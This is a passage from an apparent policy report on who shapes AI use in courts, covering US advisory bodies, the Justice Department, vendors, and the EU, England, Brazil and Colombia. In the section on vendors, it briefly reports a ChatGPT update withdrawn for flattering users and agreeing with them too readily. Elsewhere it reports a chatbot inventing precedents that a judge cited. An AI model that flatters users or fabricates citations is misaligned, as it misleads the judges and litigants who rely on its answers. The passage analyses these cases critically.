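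Funding from outside the courts can come with conditions. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation paid to develop a pretrial risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, and let courts use it for free. When the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked courts for records about it, some refused because of agreements with the foundation. The score's factors and weights are now public, but for a time the foundation's terms limited what courts would tell the public about a tool used in bail decisions.

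Software defaults influence even judges who never read any advice. If the Judicial Conference turns on the AI functions in the judiciary's research services, a judge may see a machine-written summary before reading any cases. Markovich (2026) warns in *Scaling Justice* that summaries can omit nuance and that suggested wording can influence how a judge frames an issue.

Whoever holds the logs of a judge's chatbot conversations can see how the judge was thinking. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because publishers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order covered personal accounts and lasted until September. A judge who used a personal account to test a tentative ruling during those months could not have had the conversation erased.

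Frequent litigants also write advice for courts. Before the evidence committee's October 2026 discussion of AI, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of large law firms and major corporations, sent the committee *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, which asks for rules that are "workable for litigants and companies". Anyone may make such suggestions, and the risk to judicial independence is small while opposing groups do the same, but it grows when only one side can afford to.

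### Whether White House directives reach the courts

Presidential directives on AI usually apply to "agencies", defined in ways that exclude the courts. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending for the President, issued a memorandum on how agencies should manage their riskier uses of AI. It used a statutory definition of "agency" that covers executive departments, other establishments in the executive branch and independent regulators. In July 2025 the President ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, again defining agencies as executive bodies. Neither directive binds federal judges or the Administrative Office.

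Despite their name, immigration courts are part of the Justice Department and their judges are its employees, so directives to the department can bind them.

Directives can still affect courts indirectly. A company that adjusts its model to satisfy the President's order may sell the same model to courts. Courts can also buy through contracts negotiated by the General Services Administration, the executive branch's purchasing agency. In August 2025 it arranged for Anthropic to offer its Claude models to all three branches for one dollar. The low price helps courts with small budgets, but an executive agency that negotiates a contract can also end it. The judiciary would be safer with its own agreement, even at a higher price.

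### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which includes a short passage on fake media in the legal system. The plan recommends that the Justice Department issue guidance encouraging agencies that decide cases to explore a standard like the evidence committee's draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. It also recommends that the department file formal comments on any proposed deepfake addition to the Federal Rules of Evidence, but does not specify whether the department should support or oppose the addition.

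Filing comments is the least intrusive way for the executive to influence court rules, because anyone can file them and everyone can read them. But the department also has a vote on the committee that would receive its comments, and its representative told that committee in May 2026 that the existing rules were adequate for courts. The executive therefore plans for agencies to consider a rule that its own representative thinks courts do not need. These positions are compatible, because many agency tribunals do not apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, but the department has not had to defend both in the same place.

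The plan also suggests that NIST turn its programme for evaluating deepfake detectors into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark. Judges could disregard the results, but a judge deciding whether to trust a detector would naturally ask how it scored. The executive branch would then be setting the test for tools its own prosecutors use. But NIST's scientists do not work for prosecutors, and a good public benchmark would also help defendants, as long as their experts could run the same tests.

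The plan separately recommends that federal agencies with AI-related grants consider each state's AI regulations and limit funding where those regulations might make the funding less effective. The plan does not mention court rules, and it is unclear whether a state supreme court's strict AI policy would count as regulation. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court required conditions on federal grants to be unambiguous, so a state could challenge a cut based on an unannounced condition. A court that needed the grant might soften its policy instead.

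### The Justice Department's seat on the rules committees

The Justice Department, the federal courts' most frequent litigant, also helps write their rules. The roster of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) lists nine voting members: five judges, two private lawyers, a federal public defender and a Justice Department official, who is the only one without a fixed term. The Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official, belongs to the Standing Committee.

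In 2025 the department cast the only vote against publishing proposed Rule 707, which covers AI evidence offered without an expert. It then sent the committee a 13-page comment letter, made public on February 17, 2026, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026). In the letter, the department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" and argued that existing rules already cover AI evidence and that the draft could not be easily fixed.

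The department has an interest in the outcome because its prosecutors would have to prove the reliability of AI output that they can now sometimes offer without an expert. But its letter did not decide the matter. Although the committee's delay gave the department more time under the existing rules, prosecutors would find the May 2026 redraft harder to satisfy. Furman attributes the changes to the public comments as a whole. The committee's papers for that meeting included letters from both the department and federal public defenders.

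In May 2026 the public defenders' representative also cast the only vote against publishing a change to Rule 902 that would let courts accept the official records of Indian tribes as authentic without a witness. Prosecutors in some federal cases must prove that a defendant or victim is Indian, and the change would make that easier. A trial judge had suggested the change, and the Justice Department had filed a submission, which U.S. Courts' *U.S. Department of Justice (25-EV-B)* tracks.

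The department can have more influence by arguing than by voting. In April 2026 the appellate rules committee was ready to seek publication of a proposal for extra privacy protections in appeals. The department and others objected that removing private details from the record would be costly and difficult, and the committee sent the idea to a subcommittee, according to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026). The department handles a great many appeals and knows what the work costs, so judges would have lost useful information by excluding the department.

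### The reversal on Rule 609

The department's change of position on Rule 609 is more troubling. The rule lets prosecutors tell a jury about some of a defendant's past convictions if the defendant testifies. For crimes that did not involve dishonesty, the judge must now find that the conviction's value as evidence outweighs the prejudice it may cause. The amendment would require that value to "substantially" outweigh the prejudice, so prosecutors could use fewer convictions.

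Fourteen of the 15 public comments strongly supported the change, and the fifteenth objected only to a detail about old convictions. The department voted for it on May 7, 2026. In June the Standing Committee approved it unanimously at a meeting where Elizabeth Shapiro represented the Deputy Attorney General. The committee's report for September recommended that the Judicial Conference approve it too. Law360 reports that the Conference's senior executive arm then intervened and that the department "abruptly withdrew its support".

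The published summary of that report does not establish whether the intervention prompted the department's reversal or followed it. A litigant may change its mind, and the department had done so before on another evidence rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) records that the department abstained on publishing the Rule 801 amendment and later voted for it. It announced that position in the committee, where the other members could respond, but on Rule 609 it withdrew after the public comment period had closed and both committees had voted.

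Late objections can be made public and answered. In 2025 the Judicial Conference sent the Supreme Court an amendment on the disclosures that outside groups must make when they file appeal briefs. The Conference's Executive Committee then worried that one provision would expose the names of new members who had helped pay for a group's brief. The rules committees withdrew the amendment in March 2026, removed the provision and published their reasons. If the department turns against a finished version of Rule 707, the committees should handle its objection in the same way.

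### The consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute

State courts get much of their advice from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that works closely with state chief justices. The NCSC runs an AI policy consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company, Thomson Reuters, sells the legal database Westlaw and an AI legal assistant called CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters is also a litigant, and in 2025 it won a ruling in Delaware federal court against Ross Intelligence, which had copied material from Westlaw to build a rival AI search tool.

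The consortium's working group interviewed 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. According to NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*, all of them used generative AI, efficiency was the benefit they rated highest, and all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". The consortium had chosen early adopters, which probably left out judges who had tried the tools and given them up, so the interviews show how enthusiasts work but not whether most judges would benefit. In the random survey of federal judges by Jaitley and colleagues, fewer than a quarter used AI weekly or daily.

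The NCSC's summary lists invented cases, leaks, public mistrust, loss of skills and a surge in filings from people without lawyers as dangers, but it omits dependence on vendors. Markovich's article, published by the Thomson Reuters Institute, however, calls reliance on outside vendors a consistent challenge for courts and warns that tools can meet technical requirements while falling short on transparency and accountability. She directs a trade association for legal technology companies, so she was criticising a practice that benefits its members.

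A framework that sorts AI uses by risk may be the more important influence. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, reproduces the NCSC's four-level version. Under that version, drafting opinions is a moderate risk that calls for checking accuracy, sentencing recommendations are high risk and need a human decision, and courts should never automate decisions about incarceration. The ranking seems reasonable for most tasks, but checking accuracy would not reveal that a draft omits the losing side's best argument. If courts adopt the framework as their standard, judges who check only the citations could claim to have done enough.

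### Guidelines from judges, scholars and UNESCO

In 2025, the computer scientist Maura Grossman and five judges, including the San Antonio trial judge Xavier Rodriguez, published guidelines on AI for other judges. The guidelines appeared in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a private research group whose recommendations on electronic evidence have long influenced judges. In *Mancia v. Mayflower* (2008), for example, Paul Grimm, then a magistrate judge, cited the group's call for opposing lawyers to cooperate in exchanging evidence.

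Texas Bar Practice's *Guidelines for U.S. Judicial Officers Regarding the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* reprints advice that judges should verify all AI output, read the vendor's terms of service and consider whether to keep or delete their prompt history. It also warns that a chatbot's answer may include information the parties have had no chance to rebut, a danger a vendor would have less reason to mention.

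These guidelines pose little threat to independence, because most of the authors are judges and none of the advice favours a type of litigant. But no court adopted them before publication, so nobody has a duty to keep them current, and their statement that no tool had fully solved the problem of invented content dates from February 2025. Some authors also use AI heavily. R Street reports that Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge and co-author, keeps an AI model open all day to search case records, and that Rodriguez uses one to summarise testimony. Their experience makes the advice practical, but a judge who avoids these tools might have set different limits.

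UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for the use of AI in courts in December 2025. They cover subjects including human oversight, information security and the ability to audit AI systems. UNESCO had found a need for advice in its earlier survey of judges, prosecutors and other court professionals in 96 countries. Of those surveyed, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their institution had issued guidelines or provided training.

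UNESCO's members are governments, some of which do not respect their own courts' independence, but under its guidelines courts should leave decisions to humans. UNESCO cannot enforce them, and the United States is due to leave the organisation at the end of 2026. The guidelines may have more influence in countries whose courts have no policy of their own, though a poorly funded court there is unlikely to have the staff and access needed to audit an AI system.

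### Vendors who change a model

A vendor can change a judge's tools without offering any advice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A judge who asked ChatGPT that week whether a tentative ruling was sound would have been more likely to hear that it was. The judge would have had no reason to suspect the software, since its name and appearance were the same.

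Nobody intended to influence a court, and a company that did would be harder to catch. Checking citations does not help, because an overly agreeable answer can cite real cases. Some companies let business customers keep using a fixed version of a model, and a court could reduce the risk by requiring this in its contract, along with notice of any change. The court would have to accept that the old version misses later corrections and that the company will eventually retire it.

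### The climate chapter

The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, publish a manual on scientific evidence that judges are free to disregard. The fourth edition, released at the end of 2025, included new chapters on climate science and AI. In January 2026 Republican attorneys general from more than 20 states asked the Center to withdraw the climate chapter. They argued that it presented disputed questions as settled and that its authors had ties to people who supported climate lawsuits. On February 6 the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied that the Center had removed it. The National Academies kept the full manual online, and Senator Whitehouse's requests to restore the chapter failed.

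Both sides had a fair concern about independence. The attorneys general were right that advice to judges should not come from people with an interest in pending cases. But their own states had interests in such cases too, and the Center, a public body, withdrew a scientific text about a week after they complained. Rosenberg's letter gave little explanation, so judges could not tell whether the Center had found errors or only wanted to avoid a dispute.

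After this episode, a software company or a prosecutors' office that dislikes the manual's AI chapter knows that a letter may be enough to get it withdrawn. The Center could protect the chapter by announcing that it will correct or withdraw material only after outside review and with published reasons. That procedure would also have given the attorneys general a better answer if the climate chapter was biased.

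### The case for accepting outside advice

Courts cannot set rules for AI on their own. R Street reports that 68% of state courts had staff shortages in the past year, 17% use generative AI, and 70% prohibit employees from using AI tools for court business. These figures come from a survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the NCSC, so the evidence that courts need help comes partly from a body connected to a company that sells such help. But the staffing figure is consistent with what judges say.

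Funding lapses can also slow the courts' own rule-writing. During the federal shutdown in autumn 2025, the judiciary ran out of funds and furloughed employees. The evidence committee met mostly by video instead of in New Orleans, and participants said the lapse had hindered its progress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* (2025).

Outside expertise has improved the rules. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, was among those who criticized the term "machine-generated evidence" before the evidence committee dropped it. The committee did not adopt her replacement, "computer-generated conclusions". The members would have struggled to produce such advice themselves.

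Refusing outside advice does not keep AI out of a court. Markovich argues that where courts provide no governance, judges and clerks use general-purpose tools without oversight. Judge Neals's intern did so despite a ban. A court that rejects every outside guideline because the author has a stake may leave its staff with only the vendor's instructions.

Courts should check outside advice before using it. For example, R Street's article says the version of California's SB 574 that the state senate passed in January 2026 barred judges from delegating decisions to AI, but the bill's ban applied to arbitrators.

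### Safeguards and who uses them

| Safeguard | Who uses it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of who paid for the advice | Federal appeals courts, for briefs from outside groups; the Judicial Conference, for private seminars that pay judges' expenses | Neither requirement covers published guidelines or free software |
| Formal adoption by the court | New York's chief administrative judge; the supreme courts of Illinois and Delaware | A court without technical staff may adopt a text it cannot assess |
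| Conflict rules for advisers | The Senate bill on AI transcription would bar outside members paid by AI companies | It is not law, and it would admit the companies' competitors |
| Seats for opposing litigants | The evidence committee, with a prosecutor's representative and a public defender | It does not prevent objections after the committee has voted |
| Approved software lists | New York's court system | Approval says little about later changes to a program |

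Courts would have to write most of the missing rules themselves. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise the executive branch to have balanced membership and generally to meet in public, but it does not apply to groups that advise courts.

Disclosure takes the least effort of the safeguards and is the easiest to extend. A court that adopts an outside guideline could publish the names of its authors and funders, any cases they have before that court, and the court's own changes to the text. The dispute over briefs suggests a limit, because groups have a legitimate interest in their members' privacy. That interest is much weaker for a company that sells software to the court.

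## Rules for AI in courts in the European Union, England, Brazil and Colombia

American courts have so far dealt with AI mostly through advice, individual judges' orders and rules that take years to write. Elsewhere, different institutions have taken the lead. In the European Union, the legislature wrote the rules. In England and Wales, a government ministry helps supply the software, and judges write the guidance on using it. Brazil's judicial council issues binding resolutions. Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the country's judicial council to write guidelines after a judge quoted ChatGPT in a ruling.

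### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states and overrides conflicting national law, including court rules. The EU adopted it mainly under its treaty power over the internal market. The Act treats AI systems as products and puts most duties on the "provider" that develops a system, and fewer on the "deployer" that uses it, such as a court.

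The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by purpose. Point 8(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers AI meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Lawyers' own tools fall outside it because lawyers do not act on a court's behalf, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines.

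A provider can exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that improves work a person has already finished, unless the system profiles people. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies these tests to court software.

| High-risk | Listed, but exempt | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the reasoning or outcome of a judgment | Sorting new claims by type of case | Transcribing hearings |
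| Drafting decisions in small claims | Proofreading a judge's own draft | Telling the public about deadlines and forms |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts, and suggesting how they apply | Searching and summarising published rulings | Assigning cases by workload and specialisation |
| Suggesting text for a decision from the outcomes of similar cases | Checking a finished draft for factual points it does not address | Building a timeline from the evidence |

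Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human review does not change a system's class, because a judge's involvement does not alter what the software is for. A vendor cannot avoid the duties for high-risk systems by requiring a person to approve the output, or by splitting one product into several modules that each look harmless. American policies, by contrast, often treat human review as the main safeguard. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act with authority.

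The classification is weakest on transcription. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but it does not class transcription software as high-risk because the software records testimony without analysing it. That is a fair reading of point 8(a), but a wrong word in a witness's answer can do more harm than a poor suggestion about precedents. The timeline example is also doubtful, because software that selects events from thousands of pages influences how a judge sees the facts, even if it draws no conclusions.

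Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended, so ChatGPT does not become high-risk just because a judge might consult it. But under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A court that adopted a general chatbot to draft judgments could then be responsible for tests and documentation it has no means to produce. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original company would not have to help if it had clearly ruled out such a change. It is unclear whether one judge's private use would be enough to shift the duties to the court.

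The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy, control the quality of training data, and design the system so that people can oversee it. A court using one must assign competent people to that oversight, keep logs, and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Article 86 lets a person harmed by a decision based on the system's output ask for an explanation of the system's role. The plaintiff in *Phillips v. Parlade*, who alleged that a Nevada judge had let AI decide his case, had no such right.

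The Act contains no simple ban on software deciding cases. Recital 61, part of its preamble, states that final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity", but a recital only helps to interpret the articles and creates no duty. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, limits fully automated decisions that have legal effects, but member states can authorise them if they add safeguards.

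### The delay until 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier moved the date to December 2, 2027. Systems that courts are using by then have until August 2, 2030, unless someone significantly changes their design first. A court that installs a judgment-drafting tool now could therefore use it for more than three years before the duties apply.

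The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to have complied with the rules. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only bought time, and that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A litigant might also object to the amendments, but because they postpone protection without making the eventual rules simpler.

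### Supervision without interference

Each member state must appoint authorities that can demand documents from providers, test AI systems and order those systems off the market. For AI used in courts, Article 74(8) of the Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 74.8*, requires these to be data protection authorities or others that meet the same standards of independence. The article also forbids the authorities to affect judges' independence or interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many products built on a company's own general-purpose model, but left AI systems used in courts with the national authorities.

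Article 55(3) of the GDPR gives data protection authorities no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity. The EU Court of Justice interpreted "judicial capacity" in case C-245/20 (2022). The Dutch Council of State, a top administrative court, had given a journalist papers from a case, including personal details, for the day of the hearing. When the litigant and his representative found out, they complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which replied that it had no power over the matter.

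The EU Court of Justice agreed. It held that "judicial capacity" covers not only the handling of particular cases but also any processing of data in the course of judicial activity if outside supervision could directly or indirectly influence judges' independence or decisions. This included processing data to help journalists report on a hearing.

The judgment interprets the GDPR, but courts will probably use it to interpret the same phrase in Article 74(8) of the AI Act. An authority could safely examine a vendor's accuracy tests, but it would almost certainly be interfering if it read the questions a judge had put to a drafting tool in a pending case. It is harder to say whether ordering a court to stop using a defective tool in the middle of a trial would be interference, because the order would disrupt the judge's work without favouring either side.

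Spain's law on the judiciary puts the General Council of the Judiciary, the country's judicial council, in charge of supervising how courts process data for judicial purposes. The ordinary data protection agency supervises their administrative data. In March 2025 the Spanish government approved a draft law that would also make the council the supervisor of AI in the justice system. This approach keeps supervision within the judicial branch but still exposes it to politics, because Parliament elects the council's 20 ordinary members. A dispute between the main parties prevented Parliament from replacing them between 2018 and 2024.

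### England and Wales

Before the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, the Lord Chancellor was both a cabinet minister and the head of the judiciary. Section 7 of the Act made the Lord Chief Justice head of the judiciary and responsible for judges' training and guidance, within the resources that the Lord Chancellor provides. Section 3 bars ministers from using special access to judges to influence particular decisions.

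The arrangements for AI follow that division. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), an agency of the Ministry of Justice, runs the courts. Its *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) introduces its own plan for adopting AI. According to Chambers' *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters*, HMCTS, the ministry's AI unit and the judges' own administrative office have together provided judges with two AI systems.

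Ministers have pressed for more AI in courts but have not told judges how to use it. Rose (2026), in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, reports that Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, objected to a system in which big London law firms are at the cutting edge while courts are "stuck in the analogue age". When a member of Parliament asked what she was doing about judges' use of AI, she answered that the judiciary is "constitutionally independent" and has its own policies (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025).

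Judges in England and Wales first issued guidance in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. The current version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025), permits judges to use AI but makes them personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. They must keep private information out of public chatbots and report any accidental disclosure as a data incident. They generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so litigants may never learn that a judge used AI.

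The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which followed on October 9, 2026, is firmer. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. A steering group under the lead judge for AI must assess each new tool or use before it goes ahead. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, adds that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. The lack of web access has the added benefit of preventing judges from using the tools to look up parties online.

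Sir Colin Birss, who issued the statement as lead judge for AI, uses AI to find inconsistencies in his draft judgments. "I don't always agree with the AI", he said in the New Law Journal, but he has clarified some wording as a result. The statement allows this because he still writes and checks the judgment himself.

The English system carries the same risk as the American one did when the Department of Justice handled the courts' budgets. The Ministry of Justice is responsible for prisons and probation, and prisoners regularly sue it, yet it helps supply the software judges use to test their drafts. Storing the data in the UK protects it from some outsiders but not from the ministry. Judges' privacy depends on who controls the accounts and logs, so the steering group should publish who does.

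Neither document creates its own penalties. The Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, can formally reprimand a judge for misconduct only if the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, agrees. Neither official can therefore use discipline to enforce a view about AI without the other's agreement.

Rules for litigants are made differently. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that parties declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council wants a new practice direction, a binding supplement to the rules of procedure. Senior judges make practice directions, and the Lord Chancellor, a government minister,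 must normally approve them. Guidance on interpreting the law or making judicial decisions does not need approval. The Lord Chancellor could therefore block a rule requiring witnesses' AI use to be declared, but not guidance to judges on how to weigh those declarations.

### Brazil

Brazil's National Council of Justice has the clearest power of the four to regulate AI in courts. A 2004 constitutional amendment created it to oversee the administration and finances of the courts and the conduct of judges. Nine of its 15 members are judges, and the others are prosecutors, lawyers and two citizens chosen by Congress. In 2008 the Supreme Federal Court upheld the council's ban on judges hiring their relatives and confirmed that the council's resolutions can bind courts without a statute. The council has no authority over the Supreme Federal Court itself.

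It issued its first AI resolution, number 332, in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The resolution required courts to tell users when they were dealing with AI and discouraged predictive tools in criminal cases. Resolution 615 replaced it in March 2025. It sorts AI into three classes:

- Prohibited. Courts may not use AI to predict crime or reoffending from someone's personality or behaviour, to rank people by social situation when judging the merits of their claims, or to recognise emotions from biometric data. They also may not use systems whose results people cannot review.
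- High-risk. This class includes weighing evidence, deciding whether facts amount to a crime, and reaching conclusions on how the law applies to a case. Courts must audit and monitor these systems and assess their effects.
- Low-risk. This class includes transcription, anonymisation, sorting documents, and drafting text to support a ruling, if the judge gives the instructions and supervises the final version.

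*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares Brazil's scheme to the EU's AI Act. The two are similar, but they differ on software that drafts the reasoning of a judgment, the use that matters most to judges. The EU treats this software as high-risk regardless of who reviews its output, while in Brazil similar software can be low-risk because a judge supervises it. Brazil's approach is easier for courts that want to work faster, but it relies on judges to read each draft critically, and judges with thousands of cases have little time to do so.

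The resolution lets judges decide whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped to write it. Either way, the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. California's Standard 10.80 also leaves disclosure to the judge but lacks such a record. American judges, however, have reason to fear this kind of log. Because the council disciplines judges, its audits should cover only whether and where judges used AI, not what they asked it.

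In 2023 Brazil's National Council of Justice opened an inquiry into a federal judge who had signed a ruling that cited precedents invented by ChatGPT.

Ferrari and colleagues credit centralised leadership and digital records for the spread of AI in Brazil's courts, and contrast this with fragmented governance in the United States. Isabela Ferrari is a federal judge who served on the council's working group on generative AI, so she is well informed but not neutral. Ferrari and colleagues also note that Brazil has the world's highest rate of litigation, which gives its courts a stronger reason than most to automate.

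Congress could still change the arrangement. Bill 2338 of 2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and is now pending in the Chamber of Deputies, would regulate AI across the economy. It would classify AI that helps judges investigate facts and apply the law as high-risk where individual freedoms are in danger, and would exempt administrative tools. The national data protection authority, which belongs to the executive branch, would coordinate enforcement. Some drafting tools that are low-risk under Resolution 615 could move to a higher risk class, and the council would no longer be the only body interpreting the rules. If the data protection authority tried to inspect judges' use of AI, courts would probably object that the executive was supervising the judiciary. Article 74(8) of the AI Act addresses that conflict, and a similar clause would improve the Brazilian bill.

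### Colombia

In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, upheld a ruling that a health insurer had to pay for an autistic child's treatment and transport without charging the family fees. He included his conversation with ChatGPT in his decision. He had asked it whether the law exempted an autistic minor from fees for therapy and whether a court should grant claims of this kind.

The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024. The child's mother had brought it as a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, and the Court selects some *tutela* rulings for review. The Court found no violation of due process. It reasoned that ChatGPT had not replaced Padilla, because he had used it after reaching his decision and had based the ruling on law and precedent.

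The same assurance satisfied the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Loomis*, and it is weak in both cases because only the judge knows what influenced him. The Colombian justices had better evidence than the Wisconsin court, because Padilla had published the questions and answers and another judge had already reached the same result without them.

Beyond deciding the case, the Court set out principles for judges' use of AI, including transparency, verification, privacy and the rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. It also gave the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which administers the courts, four months to write guidelines. The council adopted them in December 2024 for all judges and court staff. The country's three highest courts choose the council's six members, so neither the president nor Congress had a direct part in writing the guidelines.

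The guidelines have more weight than ordinary advice because they carry out a court order and rest on constitutional principles that litigants can invoke. A party who suspects that software replaced the judge can argue that the ruling violated due process and cite T-323. But the judgment does not define how much reliance on AI is too much, so later courts will have to decide case by case.

### Speed, force and the protection of judging

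| | Speed | Binding force | Protection of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Proposal in 2021; court duties apply from December 2027 | Binding on vendors and courts, with fines for vendors | Supervisors may not interfere with judicial work |
| England and Wales | First guidance in December 2023, with three updates by October 2026, counting the position statement | No penalty of its own | Judges write the rules, but a ministry helps supply the tools |
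| Brazil | First resolution in 2020, replaced in 2025 | Binding on almost all courts; the council can discipline judges | A council with a judicial majority decides, but it logs AI use |
| Colombia | 23 months from the ruling to the guidelines | Guidelines written under a court order; due process applies in each case | The Constitutional Court and a council chosen by judges set the limits |

Bodies close to the courts acted fastest, and the legislature was slowest. This comparison somewhat overstates the judges' relative speed, because the AI Act covers the whole economy and most of the delay came from technical standards that have little to do with courts. Non-binding guidance is also quicker to write. Brazil is the important exception, since its council issued binding rules early.

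The EU has the strongest control over vendors. England, Brazil and Colombia mostly influence vendors through the tools their courts choose, and none of them can make a software company disclose how it tested a product it sells to everyone. They do regulate judges' conduct directly, whereas the EU's rules would not have stopped Padilla from opening a public chatbot.

### What does not transfer to the United States

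Congress could copy the AI Act's duties for vendors under its power over interstate commerce, but it could not as easily regulate every court's use of AI. EU law binds courts in all member states as users of AI. A federal statute telling state courts how to use their own software would invite a challenge that Congress was intruding on the states. An executive agency with power to inspect federal judges' tools would also face a separation-of-powers challenge, even with a clause like Article 74(8).

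England's division of work depends on a ministry that runs the courts. Restoring the Department of Justice's old role in court administration to get better software would weaken the courts' institutional independence. Courts could separate advice on judging from rules for litigants, as England does, without that change.

The United States has no body like Brazil's council. The Judicial Conference mostly makes recommendations and has no authority over state courts. Congress could give it more power over federal court administration, but a single council for federal and state judges would require a constitutional amendment. Several state supreme courts already have power like the Brazilian council's within their states, so Resolution 615 is a more realistic model for Illinois or Delaware than for the federal courts.

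Colombia's method would also not work in the US federal courts. The US Supreme Court decides disputes between the parties before it, so it could not use an insurance case to order the Judicial Conference, which was not a party, to write guidelines. A state supreme court that administers its own court system could get the same result with an administrative order, without waiting for a case in which a judge had quoted a chatbot.

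## The arguments for court, legislative and executive control

The United States has not settled which branch of government should write the rules for AI in courts. Some people want courts to write them, others want legislatures to, and governments make a practical case for executive agencies. Under a fourth arrangement, the legislature orders courts to adopt rules and the courts decide what the rules require. An AI clerk that the Los Angeles trial court is testing for its judges is a good case for comparing the four.

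### The argument for courts

The retired judge Brian MacKenzie is among those who favour court control. MacKenzie (2026), in *Hardwiring Justice*, rejects the assumption that courts must wait for Congress, state legislatures or technology companies, since they already govern procedure, evidence and their own records. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, want the judiciary to run its own secure system for comparing AI models. Daniel Ho is a law professor at Stanford, and Olivia Martin is a doctoral student there. An argument that draws on both articles runs as follows:

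1. Rules on AI in courts affect how judges decide cases.
2. Judges understand that work better than legislators or officials do.
3. Rules from outside the courts endanger judges' independence.
4. Therefore, courts should write the rules.

Many rules on AI in courts barely affect how judges decide cases. Requiring lawyers to check citations or vendors to publish test results leaves judges free to reach their own decisions. Supporters of court control can respond by limiting their claim to the tools judges use for research and drafting, where even a small setting can affect a decision. Ho and Martin asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 whether a federal agency had properly answered objections to its repeal of environmental rules. The agency had received 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes the model produced a useful memo with citations, but it had retrieved only the top ten results of each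 search. A judge who saw only the memo would not have known which objections were missing.

Judges can be skilled at deciding cases without knowing how to govern software. The federal judiciary's interim guidance is advisory and unpublished, and practice varies from one judge's chambers to the next. Ho and Martin reply that judges can learn by testing the models themselves, at modest cost. Stanford runs such a system for nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. This addresses the concern about expertise but not the one about weak guidance, because even judges who understood AI perfectly could decline to adopt binding rules for themselves.

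Critics of the independence argument object that judges would be regulating themselves. Judges are independent so that litigants get an impartial decision, and a duty to disclose AI use would not make a decision less impartial. Judges could reply that appeals and discipline already restrain them, and that a legislature annoyed by a ruling has other motives for regulating them. MacKenzie would add independent audits and sunset clauses, under which a court's permission to use a tool expires unless the court renews it. These measures would limit courts, but a court that adopts them voluntarily can also drop them.

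### The argument for legislatures

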